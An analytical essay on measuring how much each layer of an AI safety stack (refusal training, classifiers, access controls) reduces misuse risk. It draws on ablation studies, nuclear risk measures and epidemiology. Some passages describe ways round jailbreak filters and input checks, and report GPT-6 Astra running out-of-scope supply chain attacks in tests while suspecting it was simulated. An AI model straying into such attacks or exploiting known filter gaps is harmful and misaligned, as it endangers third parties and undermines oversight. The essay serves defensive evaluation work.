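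The three deletions all switch off the same classifier, but the largest figure is 56 times the smallest. When the gateway treated the arbitrator's prompts as allowed, 673 more attacks got through. Most of that loss has little to do with the arbitrator's judgement, because treating the prompts as allowed also exempted them from the rule that blocks unresolved cases. The loss would have been far larger if a later check had not blocked 6,767 of the prompts again.

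The backup path, by contrast, treats a missing verdict as "malicious". It blocked 12 attacks that the working arbitrator let through, so on this reading the arbitrator made the gateway slightly worse.

Replacing the arbitrator's verdict with a constant one shows why the arbitrator had so little effect. The two constant verdicts lead to different outcomes on only 152 prompts, because the gateway's other rules block the rest whatever the arbitrator concludes. All 152 are attacks, so no classifier in that position could do better than one that always answers "malicious".

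The arbitrator had been receiving garbled text. Fixing this raised its AUC from 0.392 to 0.855. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random attack above a random harmless prompt, so 0.5 is chance. But the share of attacks the gateway caught fell slightly, from 80.67% to 80.34%. The repaired arbitrator labeled prompts harmless more often, and those labels could change the gateway's decision only when the prompt was an attack.

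Replacing the arbitrator with Prompt Guard 2, a stronger public classifier, changed only 16 decisions. Using it in the earlier stage that measures similarity, where it also influenced which prompts went to the arbitrator, changed 1,015 decisions, raised the share of attacks caught and reduced false alarms.

Each figure suits a different decision. A team preparing for the arbitrator to crash needs the 12, because the backup path would then run. A team deciding whether to pay for a better arbitrator needs to know the limit of 152 and that none of those prompts is harmless. Few people would ask about the case the 674 describes, in which the gateway loses the arbitrator and also begins to trust the prompts it was unsure about.

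Deletion was less misleading when the researchers simulated a gateway made of public classifiers. Only 47.75% of the prompts reaching that gateway's arbitrator were attacks, and the rules let most "harmless" verdicts take effect. Deletion changed 1,288 or 2,253 decisions and substitution changed 721 or 1,288, so the two methods roughly agreed. Deletion misleads when earlier layers pass on almost nothing but attacks, or when later rules override the verdict. Anthropic's cyber classifiers also work in stages, but most of the conversations they escalate may well be harmless, which would put them closer to the simulated case.

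The researchers built BARBICAN and chose what to change in it, and 20,519 of the prompts came from the project's own generator. But they report every run they made, and the unaltered gateway reproduced its earlier results on every prompt. There is strong evidence that deletion figures for this system depend on what "off" means, but it doesn't show how large the effect is in other systems.

The practice they criticise is common. They examined a non-systematic sample of 19 layered defences against prompt injection, and 16 of the evaluations measured contributions by removing or isolating parts. None used a constant verdict, and only one fully stated what happened to the requests a missing part would have handled. One of the 19 evaluations tested every subset of the defence's layers.

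### Layers with no off switch

Refusal training is the hardest layer to remove because it is in the model's weights. Testing refusal training alone is easy enough. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra without the production safeguards, and notes that these tests measure only one layer of the stack. Testing the classifiers without refusal training requires a second model that doesn't refuse.

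To estimate the risk without refusal training, a developer could test a copy of the model saved before that training began, or train a copy of the finished model to comply. Either copy may differ from the finished model in other ways. If the copy writes working exploits half as often even when it complies, about half as many attacks will succeed as would if the finished model didn't refuse, and refusal training will get too little credit. If the training that removes refusals also makes the copy better at hacking, refusal training will get too much credit.

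It may also be unclear which training to leave out. OpenAI describes improvements to Astra's alignment that range from the data mix in the first stage of training to the grading of answers in the last. A model "without refusal training" could have skipped any part of this. The layer also overlaps with access controls, because Astra would refuse less if OpenAI didn't flag high-risk accounts.

Evaluators who record which layer stopped each attack don't need a second model. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026) does this for agents by capturing everything that passes between the agent software and the language model. The method sorts attacks into those the model refused, those it began and then abandoned, those the agent software blocked, and those that succeeded. It measures the share of attacks in each group with every layer in place.

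Such a record shows which layer acted first, not how much risk would remain without that layer. When the model refuses, the record can't show whether the agent software would have blocked the action. The same problem applies to an output classifier, because a refusal leaves no harmful answer for it to check. The more the model refuses, the less a developer can learn about the classifier from the full stack's results.

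Another difficulty with access controls is that removing them changes who attacks. Suppose that with identity checks in place, 100 skilled attackers make one attempt each and 4% succeed. Without the checks, another 900 people make one attempt each and 1% of them succeed. Removing the checks raises the number of successful attacks from 4 to 13 but lowers the attack success rate from 4% to 1.3%, so the checks would seem harmful to anyone who looked only at the rate.

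No laboratory test reproduces this change. Hired testers already have accounts, and they don't fear a ban or prosecution. A developer could lift the checks for a random sample of new users, but this would expose the public to the risk the checks are meant to reduce. Serious attackers are also so rare that such a trial would probably record none.

Testers can check some of the assumptions behind access controls. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported on whether coding agents can rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, restricting the original tool protects less than it seems to. The number of people who would then try to misuse the rebuilt tool still has to be estimated.

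### How many attempts a comparison takes

Even for layers that do have a switch, the amount of testing grows quickly. To tell an attack success rate p₁ from another rate p₂, a tester needs about this many attempts against each of the two stacks:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 1% and 2%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 attempts per stack.

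| Layers | Combinations | Attempts at 2,300 each |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 8 | 18,400 |
| 7 | 128 | 294,400 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2,355,200 |

Published tests of frontier models are usually much smaller. The two successes in Gray Swan's 200 questions to Fable 5.1 are consistent with a true rate from about 0.3% to 3.6%. A layer could halve or double the risk without such a test detecting it.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but a tester learns less from twenty rewordings of one jailbreak than from twenty different jailbreaks. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found many near-copies among their 25,000 prompts, which formed 21,807 distinct groups. Allowing for this raised the p-value for the effect of deleting another BARBICAN component from 0.018 to 0.09, so the effect was no longer statistically significant.

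Running the same prompts through both stacks can reduce the testing needed to compare them. When the researchers fixed BARBICAN's verdict at "malicious", the share of attacks it caught rose only from 80.67% to 80.77%. But all 12 changed decisions were improvements, and 12 changes would all go the same way by chance only about once in 2,000 times. This method works well for a gateway that almost always makes the same decision about the same prompt, but language models often answer differently on a second try, which hides small changes.

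Adaptive attacks increase the work again, because a prompt refined against one stack may be a poor test of another. Attackers therefore need time to study each combination. Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours on Fable 5.1's stack. Spending that long on each of the eight combinations of three layers would take nearly 600 hours, not counting repeat tests to check the results.

### Testing all the combinations, or some of them

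A *full factorial* test runs every combination of layers. It uses attempts efficiently because each layer is present in half of the combinations and absent from the other half, so every attempt helps to measure every layer. With three layers and success rates near 1% or 2%, about 4,600 attempts spread over the eight combinations are enough to detect an average change of one percentage point from any one layer.

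Detecting a one-point interaction between two layers takes about four times as many attempts in total as detecting a one-point difference between two success rates, because the calculation uses four success rates instead of two and each needs twice as many attempts.

A *fractional factorial* test runs only some of the combinations, chosen so that each layer is present in half of them. It saves work by assuming that some interactions are negligible. The invented example shows what happens when they aren't. Access controls (A) remove 10 units of risk alone, 5 after refusal training (T), 25 after the classifiers (C) and 15 after both, an average of 13.75. A tester who ran only four of the eight combinations could get a very different figure:

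| Combinations tested | Average reduction with A | Average reduction without A | Apparent effect of A |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All eight | 62.5 | 48.75 | 13.75 |
| T, C, A, T + C + A | 50 | 60 | −10 |
| None, T + C, T + A, C + A | 75 | 37.5 | 37.5 |

The first set of four combinations makes access controls look harmful, and the other makes their effect look nearly three times as large as it is. In the first set, the combinations without A have exactly one of T and C, while those with A have both or neither. T and C overlap so much that always having one of them reduces risk more than having both half the time and neither the other half. The test can't separate the effect of this overlap from the effect of A, a problem statisticians call *aliasing*.

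Testing a larger fraction of the possible combinations gives better estimates. With seven layers, a suitable choice of 64 of the 128 combinations lets developers estimate the effect of each layer and each pair separately, provided that interactions among larger groups are small. A Plackett-Burman design can screen 11 layers with only 12 combinations, but interactions between pairs then distort the estimates for single layers. Such designs suit machines whose parts act almost independently. Developers should expect sizeable interactions among safeguards, because they stack them so that one covers for another.

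### Four targets and a filter in the way

In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) tried to attribute protection to individual defences by testing only four combinations of them. The targets were stubs, small programs that imitate an AI service and mostly echo the prompt. One had no defences, another had a filter that blocks requests containing known jailbreak phrases, and a third had usage limits, including a cap of five requests per second. The fourth had the filter, the limits, a login for the tools and a scrubber that removes passwords and personal data. If the usage limits count as one layer, there are four layers and 16 possible combinations.

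An automated scanner sent 17 kinds of probe and counted each sign of a weakness as a finding:

| Weakness | No defences | Filter only | Limits only | Full stack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Jailbreaks | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disclosure of sensitive data | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Tools open without a login | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Leaks of the system prompt | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlimited use | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
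| Total | 40 | 25 | 6 | 0 |

The filter alone removed 15 findings and the limits alone removed 34. These add up to 49, more than the 40 there were to remove, because the limits also removed all 15 of the filter's findings. The limits could not recognise a jailbreak, but the scanner sent its probes in quick succession from one address, so the limit on requests per second cut off many of them before they could reveal anything.

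In a later test, Maiorano slowed the requests down, and the limits blocked none of 60 attack prompts. The limits had appeared to stop jailbreaks only because the scanner sent requests quickly, and a patient attacker would have got past them. The filter also did worse on this larger set, blocking 4 of 20 jailbreaks, and 5 of 100 after another model had reworded them.

Maiorano also put a real model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, behind the full set of defences. The combined system blocked exactly as many prompts as the filter alone had. Maiorano concludes that the model's own safety training added nothing measurable on top of the filter, but does not claim that the training is weak in general. The prompts that the filter blocked never reached the model, so the experiment did not measure how many the model would have blocked on its own.

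Even the narrower conclusion is uncertain. The test counted a prompt as blocked if the reply contained a standard refusal phrase or an error code, so it may have missed refusals that Gemini worded differently.

The study is small, and its stubs are so predictable that ten repetitions gave identical counts. The repetitions therefore don't show how much results would vary for a real service. Maiorano acknowledges that the four targets can't reveal interactions and names full factorial, fractional factorial and Plackett-Burman tests as the next step.

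### The combinations that deployments leave empty

For the frontier models described earlier, real use covers even fewer combinations than Maiorano's stubs did:

| Layers in force | In real use? | Nearest available evidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | Would need a second model that doesn't refuse |
| T | No | Jailbreak tests on the model alone |
| C | No | Would need a second model that doesn't refuse |
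| A | Partly | GPT-5.6-Cyber, which refuses less and is only for vetted users |
| T + C | No | Outside testers, who already have access |
| T + A | Yes | GPT-5.6 Sol for vetted defenders, without its guardrails |
| C + A | No | Would need a second model that doesn't refuse |
| T + C + A | Yes | The public products |

The two combinations in full use don't give a clean comparison either, because the defenders who get Sol without its guardrails have been vetted much more strictly than the public. A lower rate of misuse among them would reflect differences between the two groups of users as well as the effect of the guardrails.

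Government testers often remove the classifiers, but usually to find out what the model can do. OpenAI says AISI disabled them for this reason in an earlier test of GPT-5.6 Sol. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI did the same in a December test, in which GPT-6 Astra broke into a simulated company network in every completed run. The simulation also had no security staff to respond, so several layers were missing at once, and the result doesn't show what any one of them would have prevented.

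AISI's September 2026 test of Astra looks more like a measurement of one layer. It checked whether the model would attack simulated software projects outside its assignment. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs with its cyber classifiers off, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

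The report gives no matching figure for Astra with the classifiers on, though AISI notes that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour. The 29.2% can't be credited to the classifiers, because we don't know what share of those attacks they would have stopped. Finding out would require repeating the runs with the same tasks and instructions and the classifiers on. Even then, the result would apply only to a model that strays from its task, not to a person who sets out to misuse it.

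AISI did make a matched comparison of the instructions, and Gooding reports the results from OpenAI's system card in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. When the instructions didn't mention internet use, Astra pursued out-of-scope attacks in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When they prohibited it, Astra did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%). The difference is far too large to be chance. However, Astra often suspected that it was in a simulation, and it might behave differently outside one.

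## Removing one layer at a time

The cheapest way to credit each layer uses only a few of the possible combinations. A tester measures the full stack, then every stack with exactly one layer missing. That takes four measurements for three layers, and 11 instead of 1,024 for ten. The *leave-one-out contribution* of layer i is the rise in risk when that layer goes and all the others stay:

v(all) − v(all without i) = R(all without i) − R(all)

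Machine learning researchers call this kind of experiment an *ablation*. In the invented example, the full stack leaves a risk of 10:

| Layer removed | Remaining risk | Leave-one-out contribution | Solo contribution |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Refusal training (T) | 15 | 5 | 60 |
| Classifiers (C) | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| Access controls (A) | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| Sum | | 45 | 130 |

The three contributions add up to 45 units, half of the 90 that the layers remove together. Refusal training removes 60 units when used alone, but its contribution here is only 5 because it overlaps with the other layers. The contribution of access controls rises from 10 alone to 15 because they complement the classifiers.

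The contributions don't have to add up to 90. Each subtraction starts from the full stack, so an attempt that either of two layers would stop on its own counts towards neither.

### Either layer, or both

Two extreme cases show how wrong the sum can be. Suppose a stack's two layers together reduce the risk from 100 to zero.

| | Either layer is enough | Both layers are needed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Risk with neither layer | 100 | 100 |
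| Risk with one layer | 0 | 100 |
| Risk with both layers | 0 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out contribution of each | 0 | 100 |
| Sum of the contributions | 0 | 200 |

If either layer is enough, taking one away changes nothing and both score zero. If both are needed, taking either away brings back all the risk, so each scores 100 and the sum is twice the total. (The Shapley value gives each layer 50 in both cases.)

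For any two layers, the error in the sum equals the interaction between them. Removing layer 2 from the pair loses v(1 + 2) − v(1), which is the same as v(2) + I(1, 2). Removing layer 1 loses v(1) + I(1, 2). Adding these gives

v(1) + v(2) + 2 × I(1, 2) = v(1 + 2) + I(1, 2)

The contributions therefore add up to less than the total when the layers are redundant and to more when they are complementary.

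A developer can therefore reduce a layer's score to zero by duplicating it. Suppose the developer in the invented example runs an exact copy of the classifiers alongside the originals. The risk stays at 10, but removing either set of classifiers now has no effect, so both score zero and the sum of all the contributions falls from 45 to 20. The same thing happens without any change to the system if an auditor counts two near-identical classifiers as two layers instead of one.

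### Two fires and one house

Leave-one-out applies the *but-for test* of causation to safeguards. Under this test, an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened but for the act. For a layer, the test is whether the risk would have been higher without it.

The test has a well-known weakness. If two fires, each large enough to destroy a house, meet and burn it down, neither passes the test, because the house would still have burned with only one of them. Yet few people would conclude that neither fire caused the loss. The same problem arises when two layers would each have stopped the same attack. Removing just one would not have let the attack through, so neither passes the test for preventing the harm.

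The test works well when both layers are needed. If a burglary needs both an unlocked door and a disabled alarm, it would not happen if either were missing. Problems arise only when someone treats these yes-or-no answers as shares and adds them up.

Reliability engineers have tried a different test, which counts a component only when its own failure takes the system from working to broken. *On the Relation of Various Reliability Measures to Each Other* (Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip, 1981) describes measures of this kind. They divide the blame for breakdowns completely, because each breakdown has exactly one such failure, provided no two parts fail at the same instant. But a component that always fails earlier in the sequence scores zero, however much its failure contributed.

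The shares also depend on how often the components are down. In one example, a system breaks when component 3 and at least one of components 1 and 2 are down. All three have the same failure rate and the same repair rate. If the components are rarely down, components 1 and 2 each trigger a quarter of the breakdowns and component 3 triggers half. If they are down most of the time, component 3 triggers nearly all breakdowns. In a stack where every attempt meets an output classifier last, the last-straw test would attribute every successful attack to that classifier.

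### A backup that scores zero

A recent ablation comes very close to the case in which either layer alone is enough. In *SAFESHIELD*, Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026) built safeguards for small language models that people run on their own machines. They applied these safeguards to Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with about 4 billion parameters.

The input check screens a request before the model sees it, using a list of harmless patterns, rules for known harmful ones and a public classifier for jailbreaks. The output check screens the answer for harmful content and also looks for signs that the model made something up. Between the two, other stages work out what the user wants and look up relevant documents. The researchers sent 400 harmful prompts from HarmBench, a public benchmark, through the system with each check present or absent:

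| Checks in force | Attack success rate | Successes out of 400 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neither | 16.5% | 66 |
| Input only | 0.25% | 1 |
| Output only | 6.75% | 27 |
| Both | 0.25% | 1 |

The two checks together lower the attack success rate by 16.25 percentage points. Removing the input check from the full system raises the rate by 6.5 points, while removing the output check doesn't raise it, so the output check's leave-one-out contribution is zero. But when the input check is absent, the output check lowers the rate from 16.5% to 6.75%, a reduction of 9.75 points. The interaction is −9.75 points, and the two leave-one-out contributions add up to 9.75 points less than the total reduction.

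The zero shows that the output check adds little against these prompts, but it doesn't rule out a small effect. With 400 prompts, 0.25% is a single success, so there was one success with the output check and one without it. Suppose the same prompt succeeded both times, so that the output check caught none of the 400. A check that really caught 0.75% of such prompts would still produce that result about one time in twenty. Catching 0.75% would be a small effect next to the 66 successes with neither check, but it is three times the attack success rate that remains with both.

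Zhou and colleagues attribute the zero to HarmBench mainly testing whether a system recognises harmful requests. That is probably part of the reason, but the output check prevented 39 of 66 successes without the input check in front of it, so it can handle many of these prompts. When the input check was active, it stopped most of them first. An attack designed to get past the input check would give the output check more to do. The input check admits any request that matches its list of harmless patterns, even if its other filters would have blocked it, so an attacker who learned those patterns could use them to get through.

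The model's own refusals stayed in place throughout. Without any of the added safeguards, 15.75% of the prompts succeeded, so refusal training was already stopping most of them. The experiment therefore can't show how much the added safeguards would matter for a model that refused less.

Leave-one-out can also measure the delay a layer adds, which likewise depends on the other layers. Removing the output check from the full system saved only 11 milliseconds per harmful prompt on average, because few prompts reached it. Without the input check, the output check added about 1.6 seconds. The input check made the system faster on these prompts, since rejecting a request immediately takes much less time than answering it and then examining the answer. The output check's benefit and the delay it adds are both close to zero in the full system and much larger without the input check.

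### Risk achievement worth

Nuclear engineers have used models for decades to study the effect of removing one part of a reactor at a time. A *probabilistic risk assessment* lists the combinations of failures that could damage the reactor's core and estimates how often each would occur. Engineers use this model to calculate *importance measures*, which show which pumps, valves and procedures matter most.

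Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, defined two of the standard ones for the US nuclear regulator. *Risk achievement worth* is the risk with a component out of action divided by the present risk. For a layer of safeguards, that is

R(all without i) / R(all)

In the invented example, the ratio of the risk without a layer to the present risk is 15/10 = 1.5 for refusal training, 35/10 = 3.5 for the classifiers and 25/10 = 2.5 for access controls. These ratios contain the same information as the leave-one-out contributions, because subtracting 1 from a layer's ratio and multiplying by the present risk of 10 gives its contribution (5, 25 and 15, respectively).

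The other measure, *risk reduction worth*, is the present risk divided by the risk that would remain if the component never failed. Vesely and colleagues recommend it for deciding which improvements to make first, and risk achievement worth for deciding which components most need maintenance and reliability checks. A high risk achievement worth for the classifiers means that keeping them running is important, but not that improving them would reduce the risk more than improving refusal training would.

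Leave-one-out correctly measures the effect of removing one layer while nothing else changes. It suits an outage, a supplier withdrawing a classifier, or a new jailbreak that defeats the model's refusals but doesn't affect the other layers. Suppose the classifiers in the example fail for one day and requests go straight to the model. If the yearly risk is spread evenly over the days, the outage adds 25/365, or about 0.07 units, however the credit is divided among the layers.

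A ratio is less reliable when the remaining risk is very small or poorly known. In the SAFESHIELD test, the input check's risk achievement worth is 27, using attack success as a proxy for risk. If two prompts had gotten past the full system instead of one, it would have been 13.5.

A part's importance can also change as the rest of the design changes. Rahman, Jin and colleagues (2015), in *Significance of Multi-Component Risk Importance Measures*, compared four designs for the electronics that shut down a reactor. In an early design, the processors that combine the warning signals were among the most important parts. After the engineers added a second, different processor, the whole system became more reliable, and the modules that send the shutdown signal became one of the largest contributors to risk. Once the engineers duplicated those modules too, circuits and breakers that had seemed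 unimportant became significant. Similarly, improving one AI safeguard can change another's leave-one-out figure.

### A part in the risk and a part in safety

Refusal training removes 60 units of risk on its own but has the lowest risk achievement worth in the example. *Risk significance and safety significance* (Youngblood, 2001) offers one way to make sense of this by separating a component's contribution to the remaining risk from its contribution to safety.

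Engineers call a set of failures that is enough to cause an accident a *cut set*. A *path set* is a set of components that prevents the accident if they all work. The widely used Fussell-Vesely measure is based on cut sets, and is high for a component whose failure is involved in much of the present risk. Youngblood proposed a measure called *prevention worth*, which is high for a component whose path sets provide much of the prevention.

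A very reliable component can contribute little to the remaining risk even when safety depends heavily on it. If a valve almost never sticks, few of the expected accidents involve a stuck valve, even though the plant relies on it every day. Ranking components by how much they contribute to the remaining risk would put the valve near the bottom because it so rarely fails.

When every attempt has to get past every safeguard, a layer's part in the remaining risk hardly distinguishes it from the others. In the example, the 10 remaining units come from attempts that got past refusal training, the classifiers and access controls, so all three layers have the largest possible part in the remaining risk. The layers differ in how much they contributed to preventing the other 90 units.

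A measure based on path sets can also reasonably credit backups. If either of two layers is enough, each is a complete path set by itself, so both can receive credit. Leave-one-out gives both zero because the full stack still works when either one is removed.

### Removing layers in groups

The strongest objection to leave-one-out is that it undervalues backups. A layer that would take over if another failed scores little or nothing while the other is working, and the better each layer can replace the other, the lower both score. Engineers who use importance measures usually address this by removing parts in groups.

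Blanchard and Youngblood, in *Risk-Informed Safety Margin Characterization Case Study*, describe a power plant's compressed air system with three compressors and a backup nitrogen supply. Engineers commonly treat a component as important if its risk achievement worth is at least 2 or its failure is involved in at least 0.5% of the risk. By these thresholds, the nitrogen supply and the air filters are important, but none of the compressors is.

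To see how this can happen, take an invented example in which any one of three compressors is enough, each fails 5% of the time independently of the others, and a filter problem stops the air 1% of the time. The air supply then fails about 1.01% of the time. With one compressor out of action, it fails about 1.25% of the time, a ratio of only 1.2. With all three out, it always fails, and the ratio is about 99.

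Nobody could calculate the 99 from the three ratios of 1.2. Cheok, Parry and Sherry (1998), in *Use of importance measures in risk-informed regulatory applications*, concluded that the importance of a group has no simple relationship to that of its single components. In *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards also warned the US nuclear regulator that a group can matter to the risk even if none of its members does. The committee added that the thresholds were somewhat arbitrary and that nobody knew how the choice of threshold related to the frequency of core damage.

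In the invented stack of safeguards, removing layers together gives these results:

| Layers removed | Remaining risk | Rise in risk | Sum of the separate rises | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| T and C | 90 | 80 | 30 | 9 |
| T and A | 40 | 30 | 20 | 4 |
| C and A | 40 | 30 | 40 | 4 |
| T, C and A | 100 | 90 | 45 | 10 |

Refusal training's ratio of 1.5 would fall below the nuclear threshold of 2. But losing it together with the classifiers raises the risk by 80, far more than the 30 you get by adding their separate contributions, because when only one is lost, the other still prevents much of the harm. Losing both C and A raises the risk by 30 rather than 40, because each reduces risk less without the other.

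Blanchard and Youngblood also tested what happens when engineers choose parts by their individual scores. They examined which electrical equipment in a pressurised water reactor has to survive the heat and steam inside the containment building after an accident. The equipment was divided into about 50 groups of similar components. They protected the groups that scored well and assumed that all the others would fail in harsh conditions.

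| Equipment protected | Groups | Core damage frequency per year |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original risk assessment | Not applicable | 0.000024 |
| Chosen by individual importance | 13 | 0.00018 |
| Chosen as a set | 17 | 0.000025 |

Choosing groups by their individual importance left the plant with 7.5 times the original risk. The other selection used *prevention analysis*, which looks for a set of parts that works as a whole. In this case, the set had to ensure that damage to the core would take at least two unlikely failures after any event that started the trouble. That selection kept the risk within 10% of the original.

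The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the set had four more groups, and Blanchard and Youngblood accept that a lower threshold for individual importance might have given a better result. The individual scores were also all Fussell-Vesely scores, since risk achievement worth isn't informative when unprotected equipment already fails in the model. Even so, the case shows that parts with low individual scores can add up to a large risk when they all fail.

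Removing safeguards in groups takes more work than removing them one at a time, but it doesn't necessarily require testing every combination. With seven layers, testing the full stack, the seven single removals and the 21 paired removals covers 29 combinations instead of 128. Removing pairs won't reveal every backup, though. If each of three layers would stop the same attempts by itself, removing any two has no effect, and only removing all three shows that they matter.

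Developers can choose the larger groups by asking what might defeat several layers at once. *Top Event Prevention Analysis Using a Concept of Margin* (Youngblood, Blanchard and Diaconeasa, 2024) points out that much of risk analysis is a search for such shared causes. Two pumps that seem independent may share a power supply, so that one failure disables both. For an AI model, the shared cause might be a way of encoding requests that neither the refusal training nor the classifiers recognise. Against that attack, the relevant figure is the rise of 80 from losing both layers, which can't be inferred from the rises of 5 and 25 from losing each layer alone.

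The nuclear precedent is weaker when the threat is a person. Youngblood and colleagues, writing about cyberattacks on nuclear plants, warn that estimates of how likely an attack is are controversial and that attackers may cause failures that would never occur at random. Risk achievement worth avoids part of this difficulty because the number of attempts, if it stays the same after a layer is removed, cancels out of the ratio and doesn't need to be estimated. But attackers may notice that a layer is missing. If they learn about the one-day classifier outage in advance and save a year's attempts for it, the outage could add close to 25 units of risk instead of 0.07.

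## Crediting layers in sequence

Leave-one-out accounts for only 45 of the 90 units of risk that the layers in the invented example remove together. To get credits that always add up to the total, start with no layers, add them one at a time, and credit each with the further risk it removes. If S is the set of layers already in force, the *sequential contribution* of layer i is

v(S + i) − v(S) = R(S) − R(S + i)

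Suppose refusal training (T) comes first, then the classifiers (C), then access controls (A). Refusal training lowers the risk from 100 to 40, so its credit is 60. The classifiers lower it from 40 to 25, for a credit of 15. Access controls lower it from 25 to 10, also for a credit of 15. Each layer starts from the risk left by the previous one, so the three credits must add up to the total reduction of 90.

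The same is true of the other five orders:

| Order | T | C | A | Sum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| T, C, A | 60 | 15 | 15 | 90 |
| T, A, C | 60 | 25 | 5 | 90 |
| C, T, A | 15 | 60 | 15 | 90 |
| C, A, T | 5 | 60 | 25 | 90 |
| A, T, C | 55 | 25 | 10 | 90 |
| A, C, T | 5 | 75 | 10 | 90 |

The credit for refusal training ranges from 5 to 60, for the classifiers from 15 to 75, and for access controls from 5 to 25. Two people could work from the same measurements without making a mistake, yet one could credit the classifiers with a sixth of the total and the other with five-sixths.

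A layer in first place gets its solo contribution, because no other layer is in force yet, and a layer in last place gets its leave-one-out contribution. For refusal training, these are also the highest and lowest figures (60 and 5). The classifiers get 60 in first place and 25 in last, but their highest and lowest figures both come from second place. They add only 15 after refusal training, because refusal training has already stopped most of the blunt requests and there is no identity check to make bans last. They add 75 after access controls, because the identity check is in place and all the blunt requests are still there to stop.

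With two layers, the first gets v(1) and the second gets v(2) + I(1, 2), so the whole interaction goes to whichever layer comes second. Refusal training and the classifiers overlap by 45 units, and the later one loses all 45. The classifiers and access controls gain 15 units from working together, and the later one gets all 15. A team that wants credit for its layer would therefore want that layer to come before any that duplicate its work and after any that help it.

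Crediting safeguards in one order requires measuring no more combinations than leave-one-out does, but the early steps need figures for a model with one safeguard or none, and real deployments don't provide those figures.

### Ten causes of stroke

Epidemiologists have a similar problem when they divide the cases of a disease among its causes. The *population attributable fraction* of a risk factor is the share of cases that would not occur if nobody had ever had that factor. The fractions for several factors don't generally add up to their joint effect, because removing either of two factors might prevent the same case. In 1995, Eide and Gefeller proposed *sequential* attributable fractions, which are calculated by removing the factors one after another.

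Ferguson, O’Connell and O’Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, gave these fractions a causal definition. It compares two hypothetical populations, one in which nobody ever had the risk factors in some set S, and another in which nobody ever had those or factor j. The sequential attributable fraction of j is the difference in disease between the two, divided by the disease in the real population. Apart from that division, it has the same form as a layer's sequential contribution, except that a cause is removed instead of a safeguard being added. The fractions add up to the same total in every order, which follows from the definition alone.

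Ferguson and colleagues applied this method to INTERSTROKE, a study in 32 countries that compared stroke patients with similar people who had not had a stroke. They looked at ten risk factors for ischaemic stroke, the kind that results from a blocked artery, and estimated that removing all ten would prevent 88.6% of cases. Ten factors can come in 3,628,800 orders, so the researchers drew 10,000 at random and averaged each factor's contribution over them. The averages ranged from 1.4% for alcohol to 23.0% for high blood pressure.

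The main concern was that risk factors also cause one another. Exercise lowers blood pressure, so a population that had always been active would have less high blood pressure left to remove at a later step. Earlier calculations usually ignored these causal links. Allowing for them raised the average fraction for physical inactivity from 16.5% to 19.5%, and the difference was largest when inactivity came first in the order. The total stayed at 88.6%.

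A measurement of layered safeguards has to let bans take effect. Replaying a fixed list of requests through the layers will miss this effect, because a banned attacker's later requests are still on the list.

The stroke figures are rough because they depend on an assumed diagram of which factors cause which, and on interviews conducted after the stroke. Ferguson and colleagues emphasize the method more than the figures.

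### Where an order comes from

Averaging over orders avoids having to choose one. Anyone who reports a single order has to defend it, and people usually base it on how the system runs, how it developed or what it costs.

In the invented example, suppose the access controls act first, through an identity check at sign-up. Classifiers then screen the request, and the model's own refusals come last. The developer trained the model to refuse first, added classifiers a year later and added access controls last. Access controls cost the least, and the classifiers, which run on every request, cost the most.

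| Order of | Sequence | T | C | A |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Operation | A, C, T | 5 | 75 | 10 |
| Adoption | T, C, A | 60 | 15 | 15 |
| Cost, cheapest first | A, T, C | 55 | 25 | 10 |

The order in which the layers operate is useful for planning capacity, since it determines how much traffic reaches each one, but it's a weak basis for credit. In the SAFESHIELD test, requests reach the input check first, so crediting the checks in that order gives the input check the whole reduction of 16.25 percentage points and the output check nothing. With the output check first, it would get 9.75 points and the input check 6.5. It seems odd for so much credit to depend on a check's position in the pipeline, which is partly an engineering convenience.

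Some layers don't have a single position anyway. Access controls, for example, act both at sign-up and when the company bans an account.

The order of adoption is easier to justify, because each figure compares two stacks that existed, the one just before a layer was added and the one just after. But older layers get all the credit for any risk reduction that newer ones would also have provided. Refusal training is also hard to date, since developers redo it for every model. OpenAI strengthened Astra's refusals when its classifiers were already in use, so an accurate history would list refusal training at least twice, once before the classifiers and once after.

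Crediting the cheapest layer first makes sense when you are deciding whether an expensive layer is worthwhile. If cheap measures could remove most of the risk, the expensive one should get credit only for the rest. But the ranking depends on which burdens you count. A classifier may be cheap to run and still block a lot of legitimate work, while identity checks need little computing but put off customers who value their privacy. The order also undervalues cheap layers that help expensive ones. Access controls get 10 here, although they would add 25 if the classifiers were already running.

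### Lives saved by car safety technologies

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has credited vehicle safety technologies in the order they were adopted. The agency's *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015) estimated that seat belts, air bags, electronic stability control and other technologies saved 613,501 lives in the United States from 1960 to 2012.

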